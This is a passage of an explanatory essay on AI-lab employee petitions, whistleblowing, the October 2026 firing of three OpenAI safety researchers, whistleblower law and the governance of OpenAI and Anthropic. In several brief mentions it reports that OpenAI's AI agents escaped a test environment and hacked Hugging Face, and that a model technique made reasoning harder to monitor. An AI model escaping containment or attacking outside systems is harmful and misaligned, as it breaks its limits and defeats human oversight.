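On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control. They wrote that competition would keep any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools for deliberately slowing this research, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

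The list had 1,134 names on the first day and 1,324 by early August, according to Willison. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relayed an early count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that used LinkedIn to estimate the size of each company. By that count, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. OpenAI's total later reached 394, or 3.8 per cent. That is a few times the share of its staff who signed the military letter, but far below the 96 per cent who reportedly signed in support of Altman in 2023.

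The employees who signed were hardly rebelling, since both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development nearly two months earlier, so its employees were largely endorsing their employer's existing position.

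#### Did approval make signing safer?

A smaller share of signers hid their names this time. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list that a GitHub user saved on the first day, has 867 named signers and 267 anonymous ones. That makes about 24 per cent anonymous, compared with roughly half on the military letter when Engadget counted. One would expect this drop if approval from company leaders made people less afraid.

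But the two letters differed in other ways. In February the signers asked their employers to defy the Defense Department, which had just threatened another company. In July they made a mild request to the government, and Mowshowitz thought the careful wording was much of its appeal. People could sign without believing a slowdown was needed now or saying how dangerous they thought AI was. The July signers had also had a recent scare, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

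Meta offers a partial test of whether staff need their boss's approval to sign, because its chief executive was hostile. On the day of publication Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival laboratories' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and about 60 colleagues signed anyway. Some people will evidently sign without approval, although a chief scientist is much harder to punish than a junior engineer. If a larger share of Meta's signers than of Anthropic's withheld their names, that would be better evidence that approval mattered.

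Approval of the statement did not protect everyone connected with it. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, one of whom had coined the term "pacing". But the company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

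#### What executives and officials did next

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging companies and governments to slow the growth of AI's capabilities. He said Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whether or not its rivals did, according to NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Altman and Elon Musk agreed with his concerns the same day, and Altman promised independent evaluators similar access to OpenAI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Microsoft's Satya Nadella were also supportive, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026).

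President Trump called the warnings "a hoax". House Speaker Mike Johnson said emergency regulation would lose the race with China. White House adviser David Sacks told the companies to "go ahead" and slow down on their own, and to stop pretending they needed permission.

On 29 September the president had lunch with many of these executives, announced a voluntary agreement on internal and external reviews of AI, and promised that he would "never stifle" the technology (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*). Such reviews might help outsiders spot a dangerous model, but they are not an international system for slowing research. By early December members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had passed (Transformer, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One, still a discussion draft, would let the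 government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

The signers had not got what they asked for, and it is hard to credit them with much of what did happen. Anthropic had taken its position before the statement. Altman said the Hugging Face incident had affected him "viscerally" and made OpenAI pause its training, and that incident alone could explain his change of tone. The statement's clearest contribution was to show researchers at each company that many researchers at rival companies shared their worry. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing. He also wanted the laboratories to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

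Sacks's reply is somewhat persuasive, because a company that asks the government to make slowing down possible can appear responsible while carrying on as before. The signers answered that stopping alone would hand the lead to a less careful rival. That is a fair reason not to halt all research unilaterally, but it doesn't excuse a company from taking steps that would set it back less. Amodei conceded this in September when he offered to let in outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else.

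### What predicts a concession?

Belfield tried to explain the early successes with research on labour bargaining, where bargaining power means the ability to make disagreement harmful to the other side while limiting the harm to oneself. Belfield thought AI staff had a lot of it because their skills were scarce, they could easily find other jobs, and companies such as Google depended on consumers who read the news. Widespread confidentiality agreements and a lack of unions weakened their position.

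Belfield's study is useful but cannot settle much, because it applied a checklist from other industries to a handful of campaigns, most of them in 2018, and did not compare success rates. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) still cites the Maven campaign and the scarcity of AI talent to argue that AI workers could act together to steer the technology, though later campaigns are a harder test of that claim.

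| Campaign | Share of staff | Names | Threat to leave | Cost of agreeing | What staff got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 3.5% | Not in the published letter | None in the letter; several resigned | Low at first | Contract not renewed; a weapons pledge until 2025 |
| Gebru protest, 2020 | About 2% | Many public | None in the letter | Low in money, embarrassing for managers | An apology and new procedures |
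| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Under 0.5% at Google; perhaps 1–2% at OpenAI | About half anonymous at one count | None in the letter; one senior OpenAI departure | High | OpenAI promised to revise parts of its deal; Google signed |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | 9.8% at Anthropic; 3.8% at OpenAI; 1.9% at Google's AI units | About 24% anonymous | None | Low for the companies | Company endorsements, but no government programme |

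A specific demand makes it easier to judge whether a petition succeeded, but it isn't enough to win a concession. In April 2026, Google staff made a demand at least as specific as the Maven signers' and got nothing. All four campaigns received plenty of press coverage, so coverage doesn't explain their different outcomes very well either. It may still have helped at OpenAI, whose deal drew much more public anger than Google's and was the only one that a chief executive promised to revise.

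Staff probably had more leverage in 2018 because their skills were scarce. Belfield warned that their position could weaken as universities trained many more AI specialists, unless demand kept up. By 2026, people at Google were telling Nolan that layoffs, and the hope that AI would replace engineers, had reduced their leverage. This seems right for ordinary software engineers but is less convincing for the best AI researchers, whom companies still compete to hire.

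A change in the product may have mattered as much. Google's engineers had to build parts of Maven, so those who objected could refuse to do the work. In 2026 the Pentagon wanted a general-purpose model that already existed. Researchers who disliked the contract could not easily refuse to work on the military part, because the same improvements went to every customer. To withhold their labour, they would in practice have had to stop working on Gemini, Google's main AI model, altogether.

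None of the four groups threatened to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, so we can't tell from these campaigns how well such a threat works against a contract. Belfield cites a small British survey in which 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over a product they thought might harm society, compared with 5 per cent of technology workers overall. But they left one at a time, which hurts a large company much less than losing a whole team in a week.

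The cost to the company fits the outcomes best. An invented example shows how it can outweigh everything else:

- A company can keep or drop a contract that will earn it $20 million. If it refuses to drop the contract, 2 per cent of 3,000 petitioners will leave, and each will cost $500,000 to replace. Refusing costs 60 × $500,000 = $30 million, so the company does better to give in.
- Years later, a new agreement protects $1 billion of business. This time 2 per cent of 1,000 petitioners will leave, and each will cost $5 million to replace. Refusing costs 20 × $5 million = $100 million, a tenth of what the company would lose by giving in.

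In the second case, each departure costs the company ten times as much, but the staff still lose. To win, they would need at least 200 people who were really willing to leave.

Other early successes also did not require an organization to give up a major source of income. In 2018, 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms manufacturer, and KAIST soon said it would not develop autonomous weapons. That November, 20,000 Google employees and contractors stopped work for a day over sexual harassment, which helped to end the rule that full-time staff must take such complaints to private arbitration. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) notes that in 2019 Google closed an outside AI ethics council a week after announcing it, because of objections to some of the members.

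This explanation risks hindsight bias, because a concession can easily look minor once a company has made it. Google's executives hoped for a lot of military work in 2018, so dropping Maven may not have felt minor to them. Selection bias is also a problem, as it is with leadership contests, because managers who drop a project after a few private complaints never face an open letter.

Staff and boards could change the timing of employee objections. Belfield cites research finding that expert groups are more persuasive early in a decision. Google's employees heard about Maven in time to oppose the contract's renewal. In 2026, OpenAI's staff were asking for red lines while Altman was already negotiating, and many Google employees learned of their company's deal from a leak or not at all. Requiring executives to tell staff about sensitive contracts before signing them would not give employees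 a veto, but it would let them object before the decision became hard to reverse.

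## What happens to employees who raise safety concerns without mass support?

Safety concerns usually start with one or two employees, long before anyone drafts a petition. Some months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. The *New York Times* reported this account, and twenty House Democrats repeated it in a letter to Altman, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

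If the account is right, the two employees raised their concern the way most companies ask people to, and it didn't prevent the breach. Someone in that position can drop the matter, take it to someone above their managers or take it outside the company. The last two options usually carry more personal risk, and an employee acting alone has no colleagues to share it with.

### Loyalty and fairness

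A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it. The psychologists Adam Waytz, James Dungan and Liane Young argued in *The Whistleblower's Dilemma and the Fairness–Loyalty Tradeoff* (2013) that deciding whether to report often sets two moral values, fairness and loyalty, against each other. Fairness favours treating everyone by the same rules, including one's friends, while loyalty favours protecting one's own group.

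The researchers tested this in five studies. In one, 74 people described a time when they had reported unethical behaviour, and 61 described a time when they had kept quiet. Those who had reported it used ten times as many words about fairness and justice, while those who had kept quiet used twice as many about loyalty. Because people may have chosen the nobler-sounding reason afterwards, the researchers also asked people to write a short essay praising either fairness or loyalty. Those who wrote about fairness were then more willing to report wrongdoing. The same thing happened in an online marketplace for small paid tasks, where participants could report another worker's poor work. But participants risked little by reporting a careless stranger, and a five-minute essay won't outweigh an employee's worry about paying the mortgage.

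*The Power of Moral Concerns in Predicting Whistleblowing Decisions* (2019), a later paper by the same three researchers, used a 2010 survey of about 42,000 US federal employees. Moral concerns helped predict who had reported wrongdoing, even after the researchers controlled for features of the workplace and the situation. This is a correlation, and reporting wrongdoing may have led people to care more about the values that justified doing so.

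The Merit Systems Protection Board, which ran the survey, published its own findings in 2011. About 11 per cent of employees had recently seen wrongdoing. Of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report, roughly a third said they had faced threats or reprisals. But employees said that whether anyone would act on a report mattered more to them than fear of punishment, and that saving lives mattered more still. The executives' answer to OpenAI's two employees may therefore have discouraged others without anyone being punished.

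Loyalty can also make people speak up. In 2008 the psychologist Dominic Packer proposed that strongly committed members of a group will dissent when they think its behaviour is harming the group itself, while weakly committed members stay silent or leave. Hirschman expected much the same of loyal customers and citizens. An AI researcher may see a complaint as disloyal to a manager but loyal to the company's mission, and a company that recruits people by talking about its mission should expect some of them to reason this way.

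### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in *Vox* that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company. The agreement had no end date, and they were not allowed to mention that it existed. If they refused to sign, or signed and broke it, they could lose all their vested equity (equity they had already earned).

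Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign when he left that April. He expected to lose about $1.7 million, which he estimated was about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. Few people could afford to do that. Those who signed could not tell anyone why they had gone quiet, so outsiders could take their silence for satisfaction.

OpenAI gave way quickly:

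- On Friday 17 May, Piper published her first article.
- On Saturday, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that he was embarrassed by it.
- On Wednesday, Piper published company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back equity. Some of them carried Altman's signature, which made his claim of ignorance harder to believe.
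- On Thursday, OpenAI began telling former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and was releasing them from the agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

Current staff were angry too, with good reason, because each would have faced the same paperwork on leaving. If OpenAI had really never taken back anyone's equity, the reversal also cost it no money, because it gave up only the threat of doing so.

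### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six of the OpenAI signers withheld their names, including all four who still worked there. Three prominent AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

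The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles:

- Companies would not enforce agreements that stop people criticising them over risks, or take away money in return for such criticism.
- Staff could raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- Companies would let current and former staff discuss risks publicly, so long as they protected trade secrets.
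- Companies would not punish people who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last principle is the most contentious because it leaves employees to judge when the other channels have failed. The signers defended it by arguing that ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity", while many of the dangers they feared were not yet illegal. OpenAI agreed that debate was important and said it already had an anonymous hotline.

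The letter described a missing procedure and named no particular danger, so reporters had little to investigate. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* was sympathetic to people who warn about problems before they happen. But it also found that the argument about AI safety had become "a bit tedious", at a time when the harms of language models had been more funny than frightening. That was a reasonable reaction in 2024, but confidentiality agreements often covered the details that would have made the signers' warning convincing.

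Kokotajlo later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI. He also thought the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained more say over what researchers could publish. This was one former employee's impression, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

### The dismissals of October 2026

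Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang worked on safety at OpenAI. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. They also helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator OpenAI had brought in. Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

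On 1 September 2026 The Information published an article about a technique behind OpenAI's new Astra model. The technique reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning less visible. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and began looking for its source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarised a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. The security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The team found that they had switched on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety organisation Redwood Research.

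The *Journal* first reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later, the three researchers published their letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. The table lists the main points in dispute.

| Subject | The allegation, where one is known | The researchers' answer |
|---|---|---|
| The article about Astra | OpenAI reportedly suspected them of passing on details of its model designs | They were not the source, do not know who was, and thought the article damaged their own work |
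| Signal chats with Greenblatt | They used disappearing messages | They shared no confidential information outside the company |
| Contact with METR | Korbak says he was told this was why he was fired; OpenAI has not linked the firings to METR | Talking to METR was his job, and the company was still writing its policies during the investigation |
| Talks with other AI companies and outside groups | Balesni says he was fired for speaking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details, consulted his managers, and worked with board members and senior executives |
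| An executive's email | Wang says this was the reason she was given | She had access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive email within minutes |
| A memo at board level | Rumours inside OpenAI that they had shared it | Nobody had ever asked them about it |

OpenAI has said that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini (2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*) that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. According to Chan, it also said publicly that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". It has not publicly identified the information, the recipient or the policy. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

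The company may have a good reason for saying so little, because a detailed charge could reveal the secret it is trying to protect. It also had reason to worry about spies, since police had arrested an OpenAI engineer weeks earlier on suspicion of bugging a room where executives held sensitive meetings. But these reasons don't explain why OpenAI gave Korbak its explanation only verbally, if his account is accurate. It could have told him in writing which rule he broke without telling the public anything.

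The researchers haven't proved their case either. They wrote that they did not believe they had gone beyond "the mandates of our jobs", and that they had followed the norms of the time. Someone can do both and still break a written rule, particularly if the norms were looser than the rules. The researchers also haven't shown that OpenAI fired them for their views on safety, only that people who held those views lost their jobs after an investigation whose findings remain secret.

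The disappearing messages are weak evidence for either side. A leaker would want them, but so would a security-conscious researcher discussing a sensitive subject. In 2023, Sutskever sent his memo in a self-deleting email to directors who were entitled to read it. The three researchers can't use messages that have disappeared to clear themselves, but Greenblatt and METR should know what they received, and some of OpenAI's directors should know whether they supported Balesni's work.

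The case resembles Leopold Aschenbrenner's in 2024. OpenAI accused him of leaking after he shared what he described as a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. By his account, the company also told him that he was fired rather than warned because he had shared a memo about weak security with directors. In both cases the company's official charge was about how the employee handled information, but the employee believed the real reason was safety. Safety researchers who work with outsiders have nearly always sent some message that a company could object to, so such a charge is easy to make and hard for anyone else to check.

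#### How colleagues and overseers responded

Staff argued about the dismissals, and OpenAI circulated an internal memo in response to the letter. Wang urged employees to take a stand, warning that otherwise more people would be pushed out. No staff letter close in scale to the 2023 letter supporting Altman has become public. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier" that summer, but the company had endorsed it. Backing three people the company had just accused of misconduct was far riskier, and colleagues who might have wanted to support them could not check the accusation.

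The three researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. None of these bodies appears to have replied publicly. The Safety and Security Committee can block a release on safety grounds, but it is unclear whether it could review a dismissal. It could presumably ask to see the investigation's findings, and even a short statement that it had read them would give the remaining staff some information.

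In their letter, Korbak and colleagues cared more about what would happen next than about getting their jobs back. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators lasting access, to stop reducing people's ability to monitor its models, and to explain clearly how staff may work with outside groups. They ended with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan employees posted in support of Altman in 2023. This looks like the loyal dissent that Packer described, although reminding former colleagues of a time when they stood together is also good tactics.

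Their request for clear rules is the easiest to defend, because unclear rules can discourage useful work even if the company never fires anyone else. In an invented example, a researcher speaks to outside evaluators 50 times a year and would lose $4 million in future equity if dismissed. If the researcher thinks each conversation carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of dismissal, the expected loss is 50 × 0.001 × $4,000,000 = $200,000 a year. A cautious person would then stop talking to evaluators. A rule that the researcher could understand and follow would bring the expected loss close to zero.

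It is unknown whether OpenAI staff have become more reluctant to raise concerns. The three researchers had strong reasons to predict this reluctance and had already left the company. A fall in the number of concerns that staff raise internally would be better evidence, though it could also mean that they had fewer concerns.

The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They asked him to promise not to fire employees who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until there was independent oversight. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They wanted answers by 13 November, but the letter did not legally require OpenAI to reply. California's attorney general has more power and had already sent OpenAI a subpoena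 around the time of the dismissals, but that was part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, which might never cover why the three were fired.

### Why 2024 and 2026 ended differently

In 2024, former employees had copies of the exit agreements. Once *Vox* published the documents, readers could see the threat and OpenAI could not plausibly deny it. In 2026, the company held most of the evidence. The researchers could say what they had been told in a meeting, but they could not produce the investigation's findings because they had never seen them.

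Other employees also had much more at stake in 2024. A clause that could take away the equity of anyone who left threatened the savings of the whole staff, whatever they thought about AI safety. The 2026 dismissals directly threatened a much smaller group, mainly people who worked with outside evaluators. An engineer who never spoke to METR could feel sorry for Korbak and still see no danger to himself. He might even be glad that the company took leaks seriously, since a rival that learned how Astra worked could make his equity worth less.

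The press also covered the two cases differently. In 2024, readers first learned of the exit agreements from an article about a company threatening its former staff. In 2026, most of the early coverage relied on OpenAI's version, because the *Journal*'s first report named nobody and the researchers stayed silent for a week. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) listed four outlets that had based their stories on that report. The headline of CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) is typical of the first day. Three weeks later, the summary above Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) also mentioned that the three had been "fighting to keep workings of AI systems visible", but anyone who had read only the first reports would have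 known them as people who leaked.

OpenAI's directors had made the same mistake in November 2023, when they let other people explain Altman's removal. The researchers' mistake was more excusable because they had just lost their jobs, may have needed legal advice, and had not expected the news to come out.

Giving way would also have been harder for OpenAI in 2026. A company can drop a contract clause with a memo, but to reinstate three researchers, executives would have had to admit that their investigation was wrong, or that people could break the information policy and come back. This difference may explain the outcome as well as anything the press or the staff did. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart, but each would have made OpenAI less likely to give way in 2026.

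### Cases at other companies

Most of the known cases come from OpenAI, which may be as much because reporters watch it closely as because of how it treats people. In early January 2026 it dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI-generated erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. In this case too, the stated reason for the dismissal was unrelated to the employee's safety objections, and outsiders could not tell whether it was the real one. In February, the week her dismissal became public, an OpenAI researcher resigned and explained in the *New York Times* why she was worried about the company's move into advertising. The researcher had more control over her story, because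 she chose when to leave and gave her reasons first.

At Anthropic, Mrinank Sharma, who led a team working on safeguards, resigned that month with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of punishing him. A later case appeared in a video shown with CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), which concerned an "Anthropic whistleblower" who stood by a warning about AI while testifying. That label does not show that Anthropic broke a rule or retaliated, and the testimony may have been about the technology in general.

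Former employees of xAI, Musk's AI company, complained to The Verge in February 2026 that the company neglected safety, but they spoke anonymously, so nobody could check how it had treated them. At Google, the best-documented dispute is still the one over Gebru and Mitchell. The shortage of public cases at these companies is poor evidence that staff there can speak safely, because employees who stay quiet, or who settle and sign confidentiality agreements, leave nothing for reporters to find.

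### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees of companies that build the most advanced AI models if their job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent the report.

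The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI system escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and tell their directors about the reports at least quarterly.

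This would not have covered private messages to Greenblatt, or most conversations with METR. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quoted in the week after the dismissals, said California law protects reports to the government, to law enforcement or inside the company, but not to private groups or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to an outside safety organisation and thought there probably shouldn't be one. He also said the lack of legal protection did not make the firings right, and that he would reserve judgement until more was known.

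The three researchers might have a better claim over what they said inside OpenAI, where they had argued for keeping models monitorable. If they told a manager about a "specific and substantial danger", the law protected that report, but a general worry that models are becoming harder to monitor might not count. They would also have to show that the report probably contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway for legitimate reasons. That standard is demanding, but a judge might well accept a real breach of the information policy as such a reason. Their October letter cannot support this claim, because they sent it after OpenAI had fired them.

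The two employees who warned about monitoring before the Hugging Face breach may have had stronger legal protection if they worked on safety. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. An employee who reasonably believes that tests violate the company's framework can report this as a violation of the law, without having to predict that the tests will cause 50 deaths.

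Older laws fill some of the gaps. California protects employees of any company who report suspected lawbreaking to the government or a superior. Under federal rules, companies may not stop staff from reporting securities violations to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and in July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the agency that OpenAI's agreements had done so. But neither these laws nor SB 53 would clearly have protected Kokotajlo if he had signed the exit agreement and then criticised OpenAI in a newspaper over a danger that broke no law.

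European law goes further. Since August 2026 the European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act. It protects people who report to an authority and, in some cases, people who go public, such as when an authority has failed to act in time or the danger is imminent. This is close to the last principle in the "Right to Warn" letter, but it covers only breaches of the law, and only where European employment rules apply. A private Signal chat with a researcher at another organisation would probably still not be protected, since it is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure.

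## How could governance let a justified intervention survive?

Whistleblower laws can help a warning reach the directors, but they do little to help directors who act on it. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days. OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their governance since then, mostly by changing who can vote on what.

### OpenAI since October 2025

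In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have left its nonprofit parent with no more control over the business than any other minority shareholder. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, reviewed the plan. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and in OpenAI's case those are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). After about a year, both offices agreed not to object to a revised plan if certain conditions were met.

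The California Attorney General (2025) set out most of the conditions in a memorandum that OpenAI signed. Four of them matter most to anyone who might need to intervene:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the directors of the business, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission. They may not weigh shareholders' money at all.
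- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee has to approve the company's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even if the model falls within the company's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's. He may attend all the company's board meetings and receives whatever its directors receive.

Directors can now stop a model without dismissing anyone, which is an improvement on 2023. But a chief executive who misleads the directors will usually mislead Kolter too, because Kolter relies on much the same information.

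The foundation's power to remove the company's directors is weaker than it sounds. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several lawyers, points out that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. The conditions required just two foundation directors to be off the company's board within a year. To clear out that board, most of the foundation's directors would have to remove themselves. The critics also doubted that part-time directors could supervise thousands of employees without their own full-time staff, and noted that OpenAI had not published the 2024 document that defines the committee's powers.

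The foundation's financial interests may also lead it to favour speed. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the foundation's stake at about $130 billion. The foundation will receive more shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, so the people who can halt a release have a financial reason to let it go ahead.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. This slightly overstates the case, because the nonprofit's board tried to do so in 2023 but could not keep its decision in place.

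Shareholders can also remove the company's directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. At the restructuring, the foundation held 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft held 27 per cent, according to Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*. If each share carries one vote and the foundation opposes a removal, the others need about 90 per cent of the remaining votes, which they could not reach without Microsoft. This protects the board well against a shareholder vote, but nobody needed one in 2023, because the staff could leave and Microsoft could hire them, as both still could today.

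### Anthropic's trustees and founders

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has five trustee seats, elects most of Anthropic's directors. One seat was vacant when Lichtenberg (2026) described the trust in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The other four trustees were Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The criticism is fair, although trustees who had to judge whether an executive lied might need experience of institutions more than knowledge of neural networks.

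The trustees have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy, according to the 2026 securities filing (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). If they lost confidence in the chief executive, they would have to act through the directors they had chosen.

A trust that controls most of a board's seats can also lack a majority of votes if one of those seats is empty. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that directors appointed by the trust now made up most of the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, recorded that one of them, Jay Kreps, resigned less than six weeks later. That left three directors appointed by the trust and three elected by shareholders. The seat was still empty in early October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive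 could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he surely would in a vote on his own job. But a tied vote to dismiss him would still have failed.

Shareholders can change the trust. An early account, the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), describes a "failsafe" that lets a large enough supermajority of shareholders amend the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority grows over time, because the designers thought commitment would matter more as the technology became more powerful. In October loops found no such provision in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public at the time.

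The share sale in November has probably changed who can use this failsafe. If the 50.1 per cent of votes that the seven co-founders have under Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) count towards the supermajority, outside investors cannot reach that threshold without the founders. And if Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, the trustees depend heavily on the goodwill of the founders, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive they might one day want to remove.

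He could not do this alone. The founders vote as a block, so four of the seven would have to agree. If they can't reach a majority, their votes divide in the same proportions as those of the public shareholders, according to Lichtenberg. A split among the founders could therefore leave the decision to the public shareholders. The block dissolves once it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

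The two companies also give their directors different duties. Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests even in decisions about safety. A director who voted to dismiss Amodei over a safety report would need to show that they had considered how his dismissal might affect the share price.

### The case for letting staff and investors resist

Everything that makes a board harder to defeat also protects it when it is wrong. This is a serious problem at companies whose directors or trustees choose their own successors, because nobody can vote them out and a revolt may be the only check on them.

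Fried and Reiter make this case with the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, Unilever accepted independent directors who picked their own successors and could overrule the parent company to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that seven American states sold almost $1 billion of pension holdings and that Unilever's shares fell by more than a fifth in six months. Other troubles contributed to the fall, including an unpopular takeover bid in January 2022. Later that year Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell in Israel and the territories it controls, which the directors had tried to prevent.

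Fried told Gioino that OpenAI's directors had done the same thing in 2023 because they thought Altman could not be trusted with safety, and that now he is still there and "All the board members who cared about safety are gone." That isn't quite right, since Adam D'Angelo voted for the dismissal and stayed. Fried also compares OpenAI before and after the dismissal, but the relevant comparison is with what would have happened if the directors had done nothing, which nobody knows. Still, the board plainly lost most of its safety-minded members because of the attempt.

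Staff resistance is also valuable because hundreds of people who work with a chief executive may know things that four directors with a memo do not. If staff at another company vetoed a foolish dismissal, we would probably call it good governance. The prospect of a revolt also makes directors prepare. Market Basket's board took far more care in 2025 because everyone remembered the 2014 walkout.

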